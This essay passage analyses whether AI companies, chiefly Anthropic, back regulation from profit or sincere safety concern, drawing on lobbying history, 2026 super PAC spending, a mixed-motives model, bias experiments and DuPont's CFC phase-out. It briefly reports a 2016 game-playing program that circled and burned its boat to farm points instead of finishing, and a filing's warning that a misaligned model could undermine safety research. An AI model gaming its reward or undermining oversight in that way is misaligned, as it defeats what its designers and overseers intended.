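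David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", answered the next day on X. He accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

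Clark's public reply was conciliatory. He wrote that Anthropic sold to more than 300,000 businesses, including thousands of new companies that built products on its models, and that it had learned from start-ups that simple rules would help them, especially with a threshold to protect the small ones. He wanted a federal transparency standard, and argued that simple rules now would reduce the chance of a later backlash like the one the nuclear industry had suffered. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that he told Bloomberg the attack was "perplexing" and that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, defended the company and that Amodei rebutted Sacks's claims.

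Sacks could have found some support in the speech itself. Clark said that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", that one would surely come, and that people should have policy ideas ready for it. This is a political strategy, and fear is part of it. But a person who sincerely expected a disaster would also prepare laws for it, so the passage does not show that the fear is fake.

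The claim that Anthropic was behind the state bills is weaker. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI #138 Part 2*, which reprints the exchange, is openly hostile to Sacks, but several of its points are easy to check. He writes that Anthropic had nothing to do with the origin of the bills, asked for SB 1047 to be weakened, and had outright endorsed only one state bill that he could remember, SB 53. Sacks had praised that California transparency law a week earlier as a possible model for national legislation.

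Mowshowitz also collects reactions to Sacks's post. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon wrote that it was "obvious they are sincere", which is some evidence of sincerity because OpenAI competes with Anthropic. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher, thought nobody would publish an essay that sounds so strange to ordinary people without believing it. This argument is less convincing than it seems, because a company that calls its product a mysterious creature is also telling investors that it is powerful. Andreessen made this point in 2023 by quoting John von Neumann's remark that "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin", which was about Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the development of the atomic bomb.

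### Who fits the parts

Many people who warn about AI have no model to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Marcus, who asked the Senate for a safety review like the one for drugs, is a critic of the companies. Other campaigners want to ban frontier development altogether, and Andreessen cites them as proof of how extreme the movement is. They are also a problem for his theory, because a ban would put the supposed bootleggers out of business. Yandle said that Baptists might support a ban on Sunday drinking but bootleggers would not, so by his test these campaigners are Baptists.

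The public is worried too. R Street cites a Pew survey in which 57% of Americans rated the risks of AI to society as high, while 25% rated the benefits as high. R Street believes advocates stoke these fears. Even so, politicians who want to regulate AI have a large audience of people who neither work for AI companies nor invest in them.

Critics have better grounds to question advocates' funding. McCune writes that groups campaigning for AI rules receive money from large philanthropic networks and from established corporations that benefit from less competition, but he names none of them. Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, named Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder. He asked why it and similar organisations paid for most forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, and how many employees of safety groups thought a catastrophe unlikely.

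This criticism has some merit. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, was an early investor in Anthropic, so he could gain from rules that favoured it. Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that forecasters had not always drawn on a wide enough range of expertise, and that safety groups had lobbied and had influenced the previous administration. Mowshowitz answered that hardly anyone else wants to pay for such forecasts. He added that Open Philanthropy had given $863,143 to Arvind Narayanan, one of the sceptics Krishnan had urged safety groups to consult. A funder that wanted only to raise alarm would probably not have made that grant, though a single grant is little evidence of how it spends the rest of its money.

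Opponents of regulation have interests of their own. Techdirt, a technology news site, points out that Andreessen's firm is an investor in OpenAI. The firm would profit if licensing protected OpenAI, yet Andreessen opposes licensing. Sacks's defenders could fairly cite this as a sign that his side has principles too. But the firm has other investments to protect. In an op-ed for The Wall Street Journal, two of its members wrote that it had put billions of dollars into companies that sell to the Pentagon and had met thousands of start-ups that build on open-source language models. Rules that made open models scarcer would hurt those start-ups.

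Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have more to lose from a licensing rule than companies that keep their models on their own servers. Developers cannot recall weights once they are public, so they could not obey an order to withdraw a dangerous model. They have as clear an interest in avoiding such a rule as any chief executive who asks for one. That interest arises because released models cannot be recalled, which is also the danger that worries safety advocates.

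Chip makers sell more when AI companies train more and larger models, so a limit on the pace of development would reduce their sales. They would also lose from the GAIN AI Act, which the Senate passed in October 2025 and which would make them offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling to countries of concern. Mowshowitz predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI would gladly buy every chip on offer at market prices. AI developers would be the natural bootleggers for that rule, people worried about China the Baptists, and chip makers the legal bars.

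Each side can also make a moral argument. Andreessen writes that spreading AI is a "moral obligation" to our children and our future, because it will cure diseases and make people richer. He may well believe this, but a bootlegger in Smith and Yandle's covert mode would use the same language.

The companies do not stay on one side either. Microsoft's president endorsed licensing in 2023, which made him one of the executives Yandle suspected of wanting a cartel. Microsoft later issued a joint statement with Andreessen's firm, a16z. *AI for Startups* supported market-based approaches and open-source AI. An article on the forum LessWrong describes *Reverse regulatory capture*, in which an industry warns of capture to avoid regulation. The tactic works best on people who distrust large companies, who would otherwise be the most likely to support strict rules.

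### The money in the 2026 elections

Campaign spending gives the clearest evidence of what each side wants. A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with a candidate. Two networks of these committees fought over AI in the 2026 midterm elections. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes how the super PACs backed by OpenAI and Andreessen's firm aim to block state AI rules and punish the legislators who push them. The largest of these networks is Leading the Future. Its opponent, Public First, supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which is part of that network.

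*Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept, reports that much of Leading the Future's money came from an OpenAI executive or from investors in OpenAI. Those donations show what some people with a large stake in OpenAI wanted, but they are not donations from the company, so Stan's description of OpenAI as a backer needs qualifying.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that by late September AI companies, executives and investors on both sides had given over $180 million to political groups tied to the industry. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to Bot Mutiny. They spent $21.3 million of this, or 42%, on a single candidate for Congress, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in the New York state legislature. Bores, who lost the Democratic primary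 in June, said that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

Leading the Future then became more cautious. By 26 October it had spent only $7.4 million on the general election and had $34 million left, and only 5% of all direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races. In The Intercept's original report, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) links the change to a backlash from both parties.

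Voters who saw the advertisements would often have learned nothing about AI. Koltai (2026), writing for the investigative group Bellingcat, examined more than 300 online video campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. One praised a Democrat in Utah because he had "fought back against MAGA", while another promoted a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Yandle's bootleggers hide behind a moral argument for the rule they want, but these committees mostly avoided discussing the rule. They presumably didn't think their views on AI would win votes.

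Some of the money was also hard to trace. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through new companies in Delaware, and a watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Shogren predicted that bootleggers would hide their spending behind Baptists. Here donors who oppose regulation used shell companies, rather than a church or charity, for a similar purpose.

People with large stakes in the two leading developers financed opposite sides, and a good part of the money went into defeating the author of an AI law. This spending is closer to the divided industry of Smith and Yandle's non-cooperative mode than to a single bootlegger that wants regulation. Individuals can also be hard to classify. Campaign Legal Center lists Greg Brockman of OpenAI among the major donors, and less than a month after the election he and Altman argued for shared limits on AI.

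### From a motive to a bad rule

People who accuse AI companies of capture usually rely on an argument with four steps:

1. The company supports a rule.
2. It would profit from the rule.
3. Profit is therefore the reason for its support.
4. The rule is therefore bad, or the company has invented the danger.

In *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, Miller argues that Anthropic was once small and is now large, and that nobody should let its chief executive build a "protective moat" around the business.

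Dean Ball has questioned whether companies behave as the argument assumes, observing that large technology firms have seldom lobbied for regulatory moats. Ball was the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. He calls himself a "regulation sceptic" in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation focused on global risks. The fear of moats is one of the sceptics' most useful arguments, so he had no obvious reason to play it down.

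The history of AI bills mostly supports Ball's observation. Large parts of the industry fought SB 1047, and Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* reports that they also lobbied against the milder SB 53, even though that bill no longer made companies liable for catastrophic harm. But both bills put their main duties on the largest developers, so those companies' opposition does not show whether they would also oppose a bill that favoured them. A better test would be a bill that mainly burdened small competitors. McCune claims that some versions of SB 1047 would have hit hobbyists and research labs as hard as technology giants. If he is right, the giants turned down protection from smaller competitors when they opposed those versions, and his own example supports Ball.

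Anthropic did support SB 53, but Sacks's accusation also assumes that the rules hurt start-ups and help Anthropic. Start-ups that build products on Claude are Anthropic's customers, so Anthropic would lose sales if regulation put them out of business. Only start-ups that train their own frontier models compete with Anthropic. SB 53 exempts smaller companies, which Anthropic welcomed when it endorsed the bill.

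Anthropic probably did have a commercial interest in the bill, although not the one that Sacks described. It said in the same endorsement that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. If so, the law would require little new of Anthropic, while less careful competitors would have to catch up. Anthropic would also benefit if light rules now prevented harsh ones later, as Clark hoped in his reply to Sacks.

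People can profit from something without doing it for the profit. A doctor who recommends an operation will earn a fee from it, but she may recommend it because the patient needs it. A useful test of a company's motive is whether it would still support the rule if there were no money in it. Clark and Amodei were writing about the danger long before they had a company to protect. In December 2016, as employees of OpenAI, they published a post about a program that had learned to play a boat-racing game. Instead of finishing the race, the program drove its boat in circles and repeatedly set it on fire, because it could score more points that way. This example also bears on Andreessen's argument that a machine cannot have goals because it is not alive, since the program was plainly not alive and still pursued a score at the expense of what its designers wanted.

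A critic can reply that people who were sincere in 2016 may have since acquired an interest. That interest could influence which dangers they emphasise and which rules they prefer, even if they never notice it. The suspicion is reasonable, and old blog posts cannot refute it. Andreessen advises watching the actions of people who build AI while warning about it, and ignoring their words. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma may keep racing while it wants everyone to stop, so its actions do not settle the matter either.

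### What an interest can tell us

Even if profit is the company's only reason for wanting the rule, the rule is not necessarily bad, because its merit depends on what it does. The company's interest does affect how much we should trust what it tells us.

A company's support for a rule can be weaker evidence that the rule is needed if the company would profit from it. Suppose, as an invented example, that there is initially a 50% chance that a rule is needed. An independent expert would call for it 90% of the time if it were needed and 10% of the time if it were not, so her support raises the chance to 90%. A company that would profit from the rule would call for it 90% of the time if it were needed and 60% of the time if it were not, so its support raises the chance only to 60% (90 / (90 + 60) = 0.6).

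If the company would profit so much that it would ask for the rule 90% of the time whether or not the rule is needed, its support is not evidence either way, and the chance that the rule is needed stays at 50%. To treat a company's support as evidence against the rule, a critic has to show that the company is more likely to ask for it when it is not needed, which greed alone does not imply.

A better version of the critic's argument is that a company often chooses between several drafts that would address the same danger, and a selfish company will choose the one that hurts its competitors most. Its support is then evidence of a flaw in that draft, such as a low size threshold or a test that only the company's own methods can pass. This is a good reason to read the draft closely and amend it, but it is not evidence that the danger is invented.

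A source's reliability matters most when outsiders cannot check its claims. If the only evidence that a model can design a weapon came from the company that built it, the company's interest would be a serious problem. The remedy is outside testing, which Amodei asks Congress to require. An investor who opposes regulation and says that AI cannot be dangerous also has money at stake, and outside tests would help to check his claim too.

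By this standard, we should pay more attention when people argue against their usual position. Ball and Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI, argued in the New York Times that Congress should mandate independent audits of developers' safety claims. Dossier's newsletter article *The Federal AI Moat* presented this as regulatory capture on Anthropic's behalf and treated the request for audits as proof of it. But Ball has long been sceptical of AI regulation, so his support for audits is better evidence of their merit than Anthropic's is.

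Some critics accept that the companies have an interest but draw the opposite conclusion to Andreessen's. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks President Trump is a fool to say AI needs no regulation, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Birhane and colleagues regard the companies' influence as a threat to the rule of law. If companies distort the rules, governments could have fewer rules or keep the companies further from the drafting, and the facts about the companies' motives give no reason to prefer the first option.

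### Whether useful laws need bootleggers

A company's interest in a law may even be what gets the law passed. The Cato Institute article on freedom and bootleggers bases this argument on the idea of a public good. If a town controls its mosquitoes, every resident benefits, whether or not he helped to pay. Each is therefore tempted to let his neighbours pay, and the town ends up with too little mosquito control. Economists usually conclude that the government should pay.

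According to the article, the same problem affects politics. Voters benefit from national defence whether or not they lobby for it, so few spend much time doing so, and a member of Congress would rather spend the money on something for her own district. Defence is still well funded because military contractors lobby persistently and spread their factories over many districts. Protection from an AI catastrophe is a public good too. A voter would be just as safe if other people did the campaigning, but a company that expected to profit from a safety law would have a reason to pay for lobbyists year after year.

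In return for this help, companies get rules that suit them. The article says American car companies supported President Obama's stricter federal standards for fuel economy. They gained a single national standard in place of a growing number of state ones, many of them stricter. They also kept easier limits for light trucks, which were especially profitable for them and less important to their Asian competitors. The article argues that a higher petrol tax could have reduced pollution more at a lower cost, but it does not mention any companies lobbying for one. If there were none, the realistic alternative to the flawed standards may have been no new standards.

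AI laws may need bootleggers less than most laws do, because so many voters are already worried about AI. Politicians sometimes pass a law simply because voters are angry, as Lee's example of price gouging shows. But voters may no longer be angry by the time a complicated law reaches a vote, and the companies will still have lobbyists then.

A favour granted to win a company's support for a law can also outlast the law's benefit to the public. The article cites the economist Gordon Tullock, who observed that competition often erodes the profits from a special favour while the favour stays in place. By then companies have paid for it and planned around it, so they would lose money if the government withdrew it. Suppose Congress won a developer's support for a safety law by limiting the number of licences. New investors would buy into the licensed companies at prices that already included the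 extra profit expected from the limit. They would earn only an ordinary return, but they would fight to keep the limit even if the public no longer got anything in exchange.

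## Whether one person or company can hold both motives

Under Smith and Yandle's definitions, one organisation can be both bootlegger and Baptist. Profit and alarm could therefore both explain Amodei's requests for regulation, although his critics and defenders argue as if only one could. But Yandle's model does not describe how the two motives combine in a single decision, or what happens when they favour different rules.

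### What it means to be sincere

Arguments about whether an executive is sincere usually mix up three questions:

- Does he believe what he says about the risk?
- Does the belief move him to act?
- Would he act the same way if there were no profit in it?

Believing something does not guarantee acting on it. Many smokers believe that smoking may kill them and still smoke. A homeowner who worries about the climate may install solar panels only once they also cut her electricity bill. Her worry is real and contributes to her decision, but it is not enough on its own.

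Suppose a doctor owns the patent on an effective drug and earns a royalty whenever she prescribes it. She would prescribe it without the royalty because it helps her patients, and she would prescribe it for the royalty even if she didn't care about them. Her action is overdetermined, meaning either motive would have been enough on its own. Whether she "really" did it for the money is therefore a bad question, and counting her prescriptions couldn't answer it.

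We can learn more about her motives from her other decisions. Some patients would do better on a cheaper drug that someone else makes, and for them she has to choose between their health and her royalty. In the same way, a company's motives are easiest to judge when the safest rules would not be the most profitable for it.

An essay on the forum LessWrong, *anthropic has solved alignment*, argues that self-interest can explain every move Anthropic makes and that every move also serves its mission. According to the essay, Anthropic benefits even when Chinese developers copy Claude's abilities and strip out its safeguards, because this strengthens the company's case for export controls. If every move fits both motives, Anthropic's moves are not evidence for either one.

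### A model of mixed motives

Suppose a company compares each possible rule with having no rule, and supports it if

Δπ + λS > 0

Δπ is the change in the company's profit and S is the safety that the rule adds for everyone. λ is the company's concern for safety, measured as the profit it would give up for one more unit of safety. A company with a λ of zero cares only about money. If it can choose among several rules, it asks for the one with the highest total. In this invented menu, the last three columns give the totals for three levels of concern:

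| Rule | Profit change | Safety gain | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 10 | −2 | 8 | **28** |
| B | +3 | 8 | 3 | **11** | 27 |
| C | +5 | 1 | **5** | 6 | 8 |

The selfish company picks C, which is profitable but adds almost no safety. At λ = 1 the company cares enough about safety to pick B, which gives up 2 units of profit for 7 more units of safety, but not enough to pick A, which costs another 5 units of profit for only 2 more units of safety. It switches to A only when λ is above 2.5.

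Any company with a λ above 0.2 would support A if the only alternative were no rule. A company therefore needs much less concern to endorse somebody else's bill, even a costly one, than to propose the safest rule when it can choose the terms.

The three questions about sincerity correspond to different parts of the model. The company's belief about the risk affects S, and λ measures how much that belief influences its choice. To test whether the company would act the same without the profit, we set Δπ to zero. At λ = 1, it would then switch from B to A.

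So far the company has judged the rules correctly. Suppose instead that a company with a λ of 3 has persuaded itself that B is as safe as A, and rates B's safety gain at 10. B is then worth 33 to it and A is still worth 28, so it asks for B. Caring more about safety would not help, because a company that thinks two rules are equally safe will choose the more profitable one whatever its λ. Even an overestimate of about 4% would be enough, because the company switches to B once it rates B's safety gain above 8.33.

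The public loses 2 units of safety through this mistake, but would have lost 9 if a purely selfish company had got its way. Critics may be right that a company's proposals always seem to suit the company and still be wrong to conclude that its concern is fake.

### Do people's interests change what they believe?

The model assumes that a sincere company might overrate a rule it profits from. Economists and psychologists have tested whether people make this kind of mistake, and the best-known experiments use a lawsuit. *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining* (Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues, 1993) introduced the format. A motorcyclist sues a driver for $100,000 after an accident. Two people play the plaintiff and defendant, read the same 27 pages of evidence, and have 30 minutes to settle. Each pays $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without a deal.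 If they fail to settle, the defendant pays what a real judge awarded on the same evidence, which was $30,560, a figure neither of them knows during the negotiation.

Before bargaining, each participant privately guesses what the judge awarded. In later versions the experimenters rewarded accurate guesses, so participants had no reason to bluff. Plaintiffs still guessed much higher than defendants. The gap averaged about $14,500 among the 160 participants in the 1993 experiment, according to a table of results from several such studies in *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021).

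In another version, from 1995, some participants learned their side only after reading the file. Those who knew their side beforehand disagreed more, by roughly one standard deviation (a measure of how much answers usually vary). An exact replication found an effect about half as large. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, conclude from experiments like these that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively. People who already know their side seem to give more weight to the pages that help them.

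Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, tested a way to reduce the bias. They ran the lawsuit experiment with 98 business students and asked half of the pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. The two sides' guesses differed by an average of $21,783 in ordinary pairs and $4,676 in pairs that had made the list. Of the ordinary pairs, 35% failed to settle, compared with 4% of the others. In an earlier experiment, telling people about the bias had no effect. They expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

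Those participants were students with a few hours' involvement. Schwardmann and colleagues went to four international debating competitions between 2019 and 2021 to find out whether experienced debaters make the same mistake when their reputations are at stake. The organisers assign debaters to a side at random and give them 15 minutes to prepare. Just before the debate, the researchers asked each debater how likely certain relevant factual claims were to be true, and how likely teams on the same side in other rooms were to win, and paid them for accuracy. The study covered 473 debaters from 58 countries and 19 topics.

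After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters on the two sides differed by about 7 percentage points on the facts and by 6 points on which side would win elsewhere. Before they knew their sides, they had not differed on the facts. After an hour of hearing the other side's arguments, the gaps were about 5 and 8 points. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no significant difference. More experienced debaters were less biased about the facts but just as biased about which side had the stronger case. Before the debate, the side debaters were assigned had no significant effect on how they divided money between charities, one of which favoured a side of the motion.

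The effects were only about a fifth as large as the average in laboratory studies. But when two draft laws are close in merit, a small bias can change which one a company prefers, as the 4% error in the model illustrates. Debaters also scored higher when their beliefs happened to match the side they had to argue. If that holds outside debating, a company's best lobbyists will tend to be people who believe in the positions they argue for.

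Applying this to AI executives takes some care, because they were not randomly assigned to a side. Some chose the work because of what they already believed, so their beliefs about AI's dangers need not come from their jobs. The experiments also measured beliefs about disputed facts in a balanced case, so they do not show that people can convince themselves an imaginary catastrophe is real.

An AI company's interest also does not always lead it to exaggerate the danger. It gains when officials believe AI is dangerous enough to need the rules it prefers, but it would have no business if AI were too dangerous to build. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he thinks AI can be built safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He may be right, but the bargaining experiments give more reason to check this belief than any other, because everyone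 at Anthropic needs it to be true.

### Whose concern counts in a company

People in a company want different things, so the company may not have a single λ. Suppose the founders of an AI company have a λ of 3, the staff 1 and the investors 0. In the menu above, the founders want rule A, the staff want B and the investors want C. If each group had one vote, B would beat A with the votes of staff and investors, and beat C with the votes of staff and founders. The company would then ask for B. Outsiders might call that a cynical compromise, although the founders wanted something stricter and the staff got the rule they sincerely preferred. If the investors alone decided, the same company would ask for C.

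So it matters who holds the votes. Anthropic went public in November 2026, raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). In the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) it filed with the US securities regulator before the sale, Anthropic calls its structure "novel".

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of other people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. In the model's terms, the law requires the directors to have a λ above zero but does not specify its value.

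Directors of a public benefit corporation still have more freedom than directors usually have. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, on Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Gadinis argues that even directors who thought Musk was the wrong person to run Twitter could not have refused a price so far above its value without breaching their duty to shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation could also have considered other things.

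Anthropic doubted that this form was enough. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the company wanted a legal structure that would commit it to safety while letting investors make a profit, so it added a trust. The five trustees vote a special share that pays them nothing and that they cannot sell. In the model, their profit term is zero, so they would choose A if they cared about safety at all.

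The trust's share generally lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. According to Ortutay, though, the trust elects only three of the seven directors itself, and shareholders elect another three. The trust also nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control. Gadinis points out that trustees who disagree with the company cannot overrule its everyday decisions. They would have to remove directors, and they may be unable to remove a majority.

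The seven founders hold most of the power. Another special share gives them 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of directors the trust does not choose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely and, together with the employees, can overrule the trust. In June, before these terms were public, Fortune (2026) reported on a different concern in a Harvard paper, that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust.

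The founders' votes protect them from shareholders who care only about profit, so if the founders choose the profitable rule, they cannot easily blame those shareholders.

They have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. If a founder counts only the money she will keep, any change in profit matters a fifth as much to her, so she would choose A over B at any λ above 0.5, instead of 2.5. But a founder who plans to spend her fortune on good causes may want it to be as large as possible, in which case the pledge gives her a moral reason to prefer the more profitable rule.

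The staff have mixed motives too. Amodei writes that many joined because of a particular responsible practice, which most presumably want the company to keep. They also own shares, and *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reports that they could sell 10% of them on the first day of trading. Customers can leave, though they have no vote. In Ortutay's article, Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, asks whether American developers will loosen their safeguards when Chinese models will answer anything. She thinks the real test will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

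### What Anthropic tells investors

Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation. A company doing this would have reason to sound alarmed when talking to policymakers but calm when talking to investors, and Anthropic's securities filing shows what it tells investors. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) found that about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages describe risks. In the filing, Anthropic says that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that people inside the company share this concern. It says that its models increasingly write its code and do its safety research, so a model with the wrong goals could undermine that work. It also warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

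Anthropic therefore tells potential investors about the danger too. This is some evidence against the idea that it invented the danger for legislators, but the evidence is limited because investors can sue a company that hides a risk and have little reason to complain about one that lists too many.

Mowshowitz, who takes the danger very seriously, was disappointed by the filing's tone. He thinks it mentions existential risk only briefly, plays down how much Anthropic would give up for safety, and makes the company sound as normal as possible. If he is right, Anthropic's emphasis changes somewhat with its audience, in the direction one would expect from its interests.

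He also finds a sharper conflict. He reads Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and in his view the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Yet Amodei's November proposal would have Congress set speed limits to prevent *full* recursive self-improvement. A company could hold both positions if it wanted a limit on everyone and meant to race until the law imposed one. But investors would be buying shares in a plan that the chief executive wants the law to restrict, and Anthropic would have a strong interest in how Congress defined "full".

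### The race to the top

Amodei sees commercial success as one way to make AI safer, so he doesn't think profit and safety simply compete. This is part of his theory of Anthropic's purpose, which he calls the "race to the top". The idea is that one company shows a responsible practice is possible, and competition then pushes others to copy it. He denies that the theory means rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds a dangerous kind.

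Hiring is his main example. When a candidate accepts a job because of some practice at Anthropic, he asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that, almost without fail, those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done so. He reports a similar effect on customers and the press. He also notes that the White House accord recommended steps similar to the embedded evaluators Anthropic had already committed to. These are one executive's observations, without counts or a comparison, and companies under the same public pressure might have adopted the same practices anyway.

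Amodei admits to a "real tension". The company in the lead has more influence over the others in a race to the top, but taking the lead also speeds up the whole field.

The theory has an awkward effect on the λ model. Suppose the company believes that each unit of profit adds μ units of safety, because success gives it more influence over its competitors. It then values a rule at

Δπ + λ(S + μΔπ)

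With λ at 3 and μ at 0.5, A is worth 25 and B is worth 31.5, so a company that would have chosen A now chooses B. If μ is above 0.4, it will choose B however much it cares about safety, because it believes the profit from B will end up making the world safer than A would.

That choice is correct if the company has judged its influence correctly. But μ is very hard to measure, and everyone at the company would like it to be large. Belief in one's own good influence can also justify a faster release or a weaker law as easily as a share sale, and there is no obvious limit to what else it can justify. People who sincerely hold this belief could behave much like people who care only about money, without feeling any conflict.

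### Karpf's objection and the costs Anthropic has borne

Dave Karpf, who studies the writings of technology executives, says in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that he believes Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes. He argues, however, that Amodei's concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Of the three questions, Karpf answers yes to the one about belief, but he doubts that the belief changes what Amodei does when money is at stake.

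He also thinks that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, since they would make its competitors adopt the tests and audits it already has. Karpf (2026) goes further in his newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writing that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned". He would rather have government make AI companies liable when their products break into websites, and strictly enforce that liability. He says the industry will not ask for harsh penalties for itself.

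"Cannot be aligned" is too strong, because Rule B is good for both the company and the public, and most people would rather have it than no rule. Karpf's claim is more defensible if he means that the company's interests and the public's will diverge at some point, as they do in the choice between A and B, and that the company should not be the one to choose.

The share sale is harder to interpret than Karpf suggests. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the sale, which supports Karpf, because the company did not need money immediately. But it had also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power. A delay would have reduced the danger only if it had slowed the company down, and competitors might then have moved ahead. Gadinis expects the listing to benefit the public somewhat, because investors will ask questions and a listed company has to publish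 its finances.

Anthropic can point to sacrifices it has made. The largest one visible to outsiders comes from its dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic would not let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, according to Nolan, President Trump said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September. Anthropic warns investors that the dispute could seriously damage its reputation however the case ends, and that customers may delay purchases or go elsewhere.

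A company with a λ of zero would probably have given in, unless it expected refusing to attract enough customers and recruits to offset its losses. The refusal also suggests that the model is limited, because the founders may regard some uses of AI as wrong however much money is at stake, and no finite λ can represent that. But the dispute was about surveillance and weapons, so it is weaker evidence of what Anthropic would give up to prevent the catastrophes it wants legislation to address.

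Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model bears more directly on that question, but the company has not published what it lost by waiting. Amodei also writes that the company has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Without amounts, an outsider cannot tell whether these were large sacrifices for a company that raised $81.3 billion in a single share sale.

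The costs a company has accepted are compatible with Karpf's objection. A company that accepts rule A when the alternative is no rule has shown that its λ is at least 0.2. If it then asks for B when it could have had A, its λ is at most 2.5, unless it has overrated B. The costs it has accepted therefore put a lower limit on its concern for safety, and the safety it has passed up puts an upper limit on it. Karpf and Anthropic each describe one of these limits, and neither has evidence that would much narrow the range between them.

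### DuPont and the ozone layer

At least one company, the chemical maker DuPont, has supported a ban on its own product. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont disputed the evidence but promised to stop production if reputable science showed a danger to health.

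DuPont began to look for substitutes. But by the early 1980s the US government had lost interest in further restrictions, and customers would not pay more for a substitute while CFCs were legal and cheap. DuPont largely stopped the research and helped to lead an industry alliance against new limits. The company did not act on its concern when there was no profit in doing so. Official estimates of the damage had also fallen in those years, so it may have become less convinced of the danger.

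In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next year DuPont came out in favour of international limits on CFCs and revived its research into substitutes. The science was not yet settled, but the company had good commercial reasons. The United States might otherwise have restricted CFCs on its own, which would have hurt American producers and spared European ones. A treaty would bind all producers and create a market for substitutes, which DuPont was well placed to supply. In September 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve the use of CFCs by the end of the century.

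The events of March 1988 are harder to explain by profit alone. Three senators had asked DuPont to keep its old promise. On 4 March its chairman, Richard Heckert, told them that the evidence did not call for drastic cuts. On 15 March a NASA-led panel of scientists reported that ozone had declined over the Northern Hemisphere too. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

The evidence had changed in those three weeks, while the market for substitutes can hardly have changed much. But the panel's report also made a stricter treaty much more likely, and a purely commercial company might have decided to act before one was adopted. Either motive alone would probably have been enough to produce DuPont's decision, as with the doctor's prescription.

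DuPont's interest did influence which solution it preferred. Some of the substitutes also damaged the ozone layer, though far less than CFCs, and DuPont wanted many years to sell them before they too were phased out. This looks like a preference for B over A. Even so, governments tightened the treaty into a full ban, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. DuPont expected to profit from the rule it helped bring about, and the public was much better off than it would have been without the rule.

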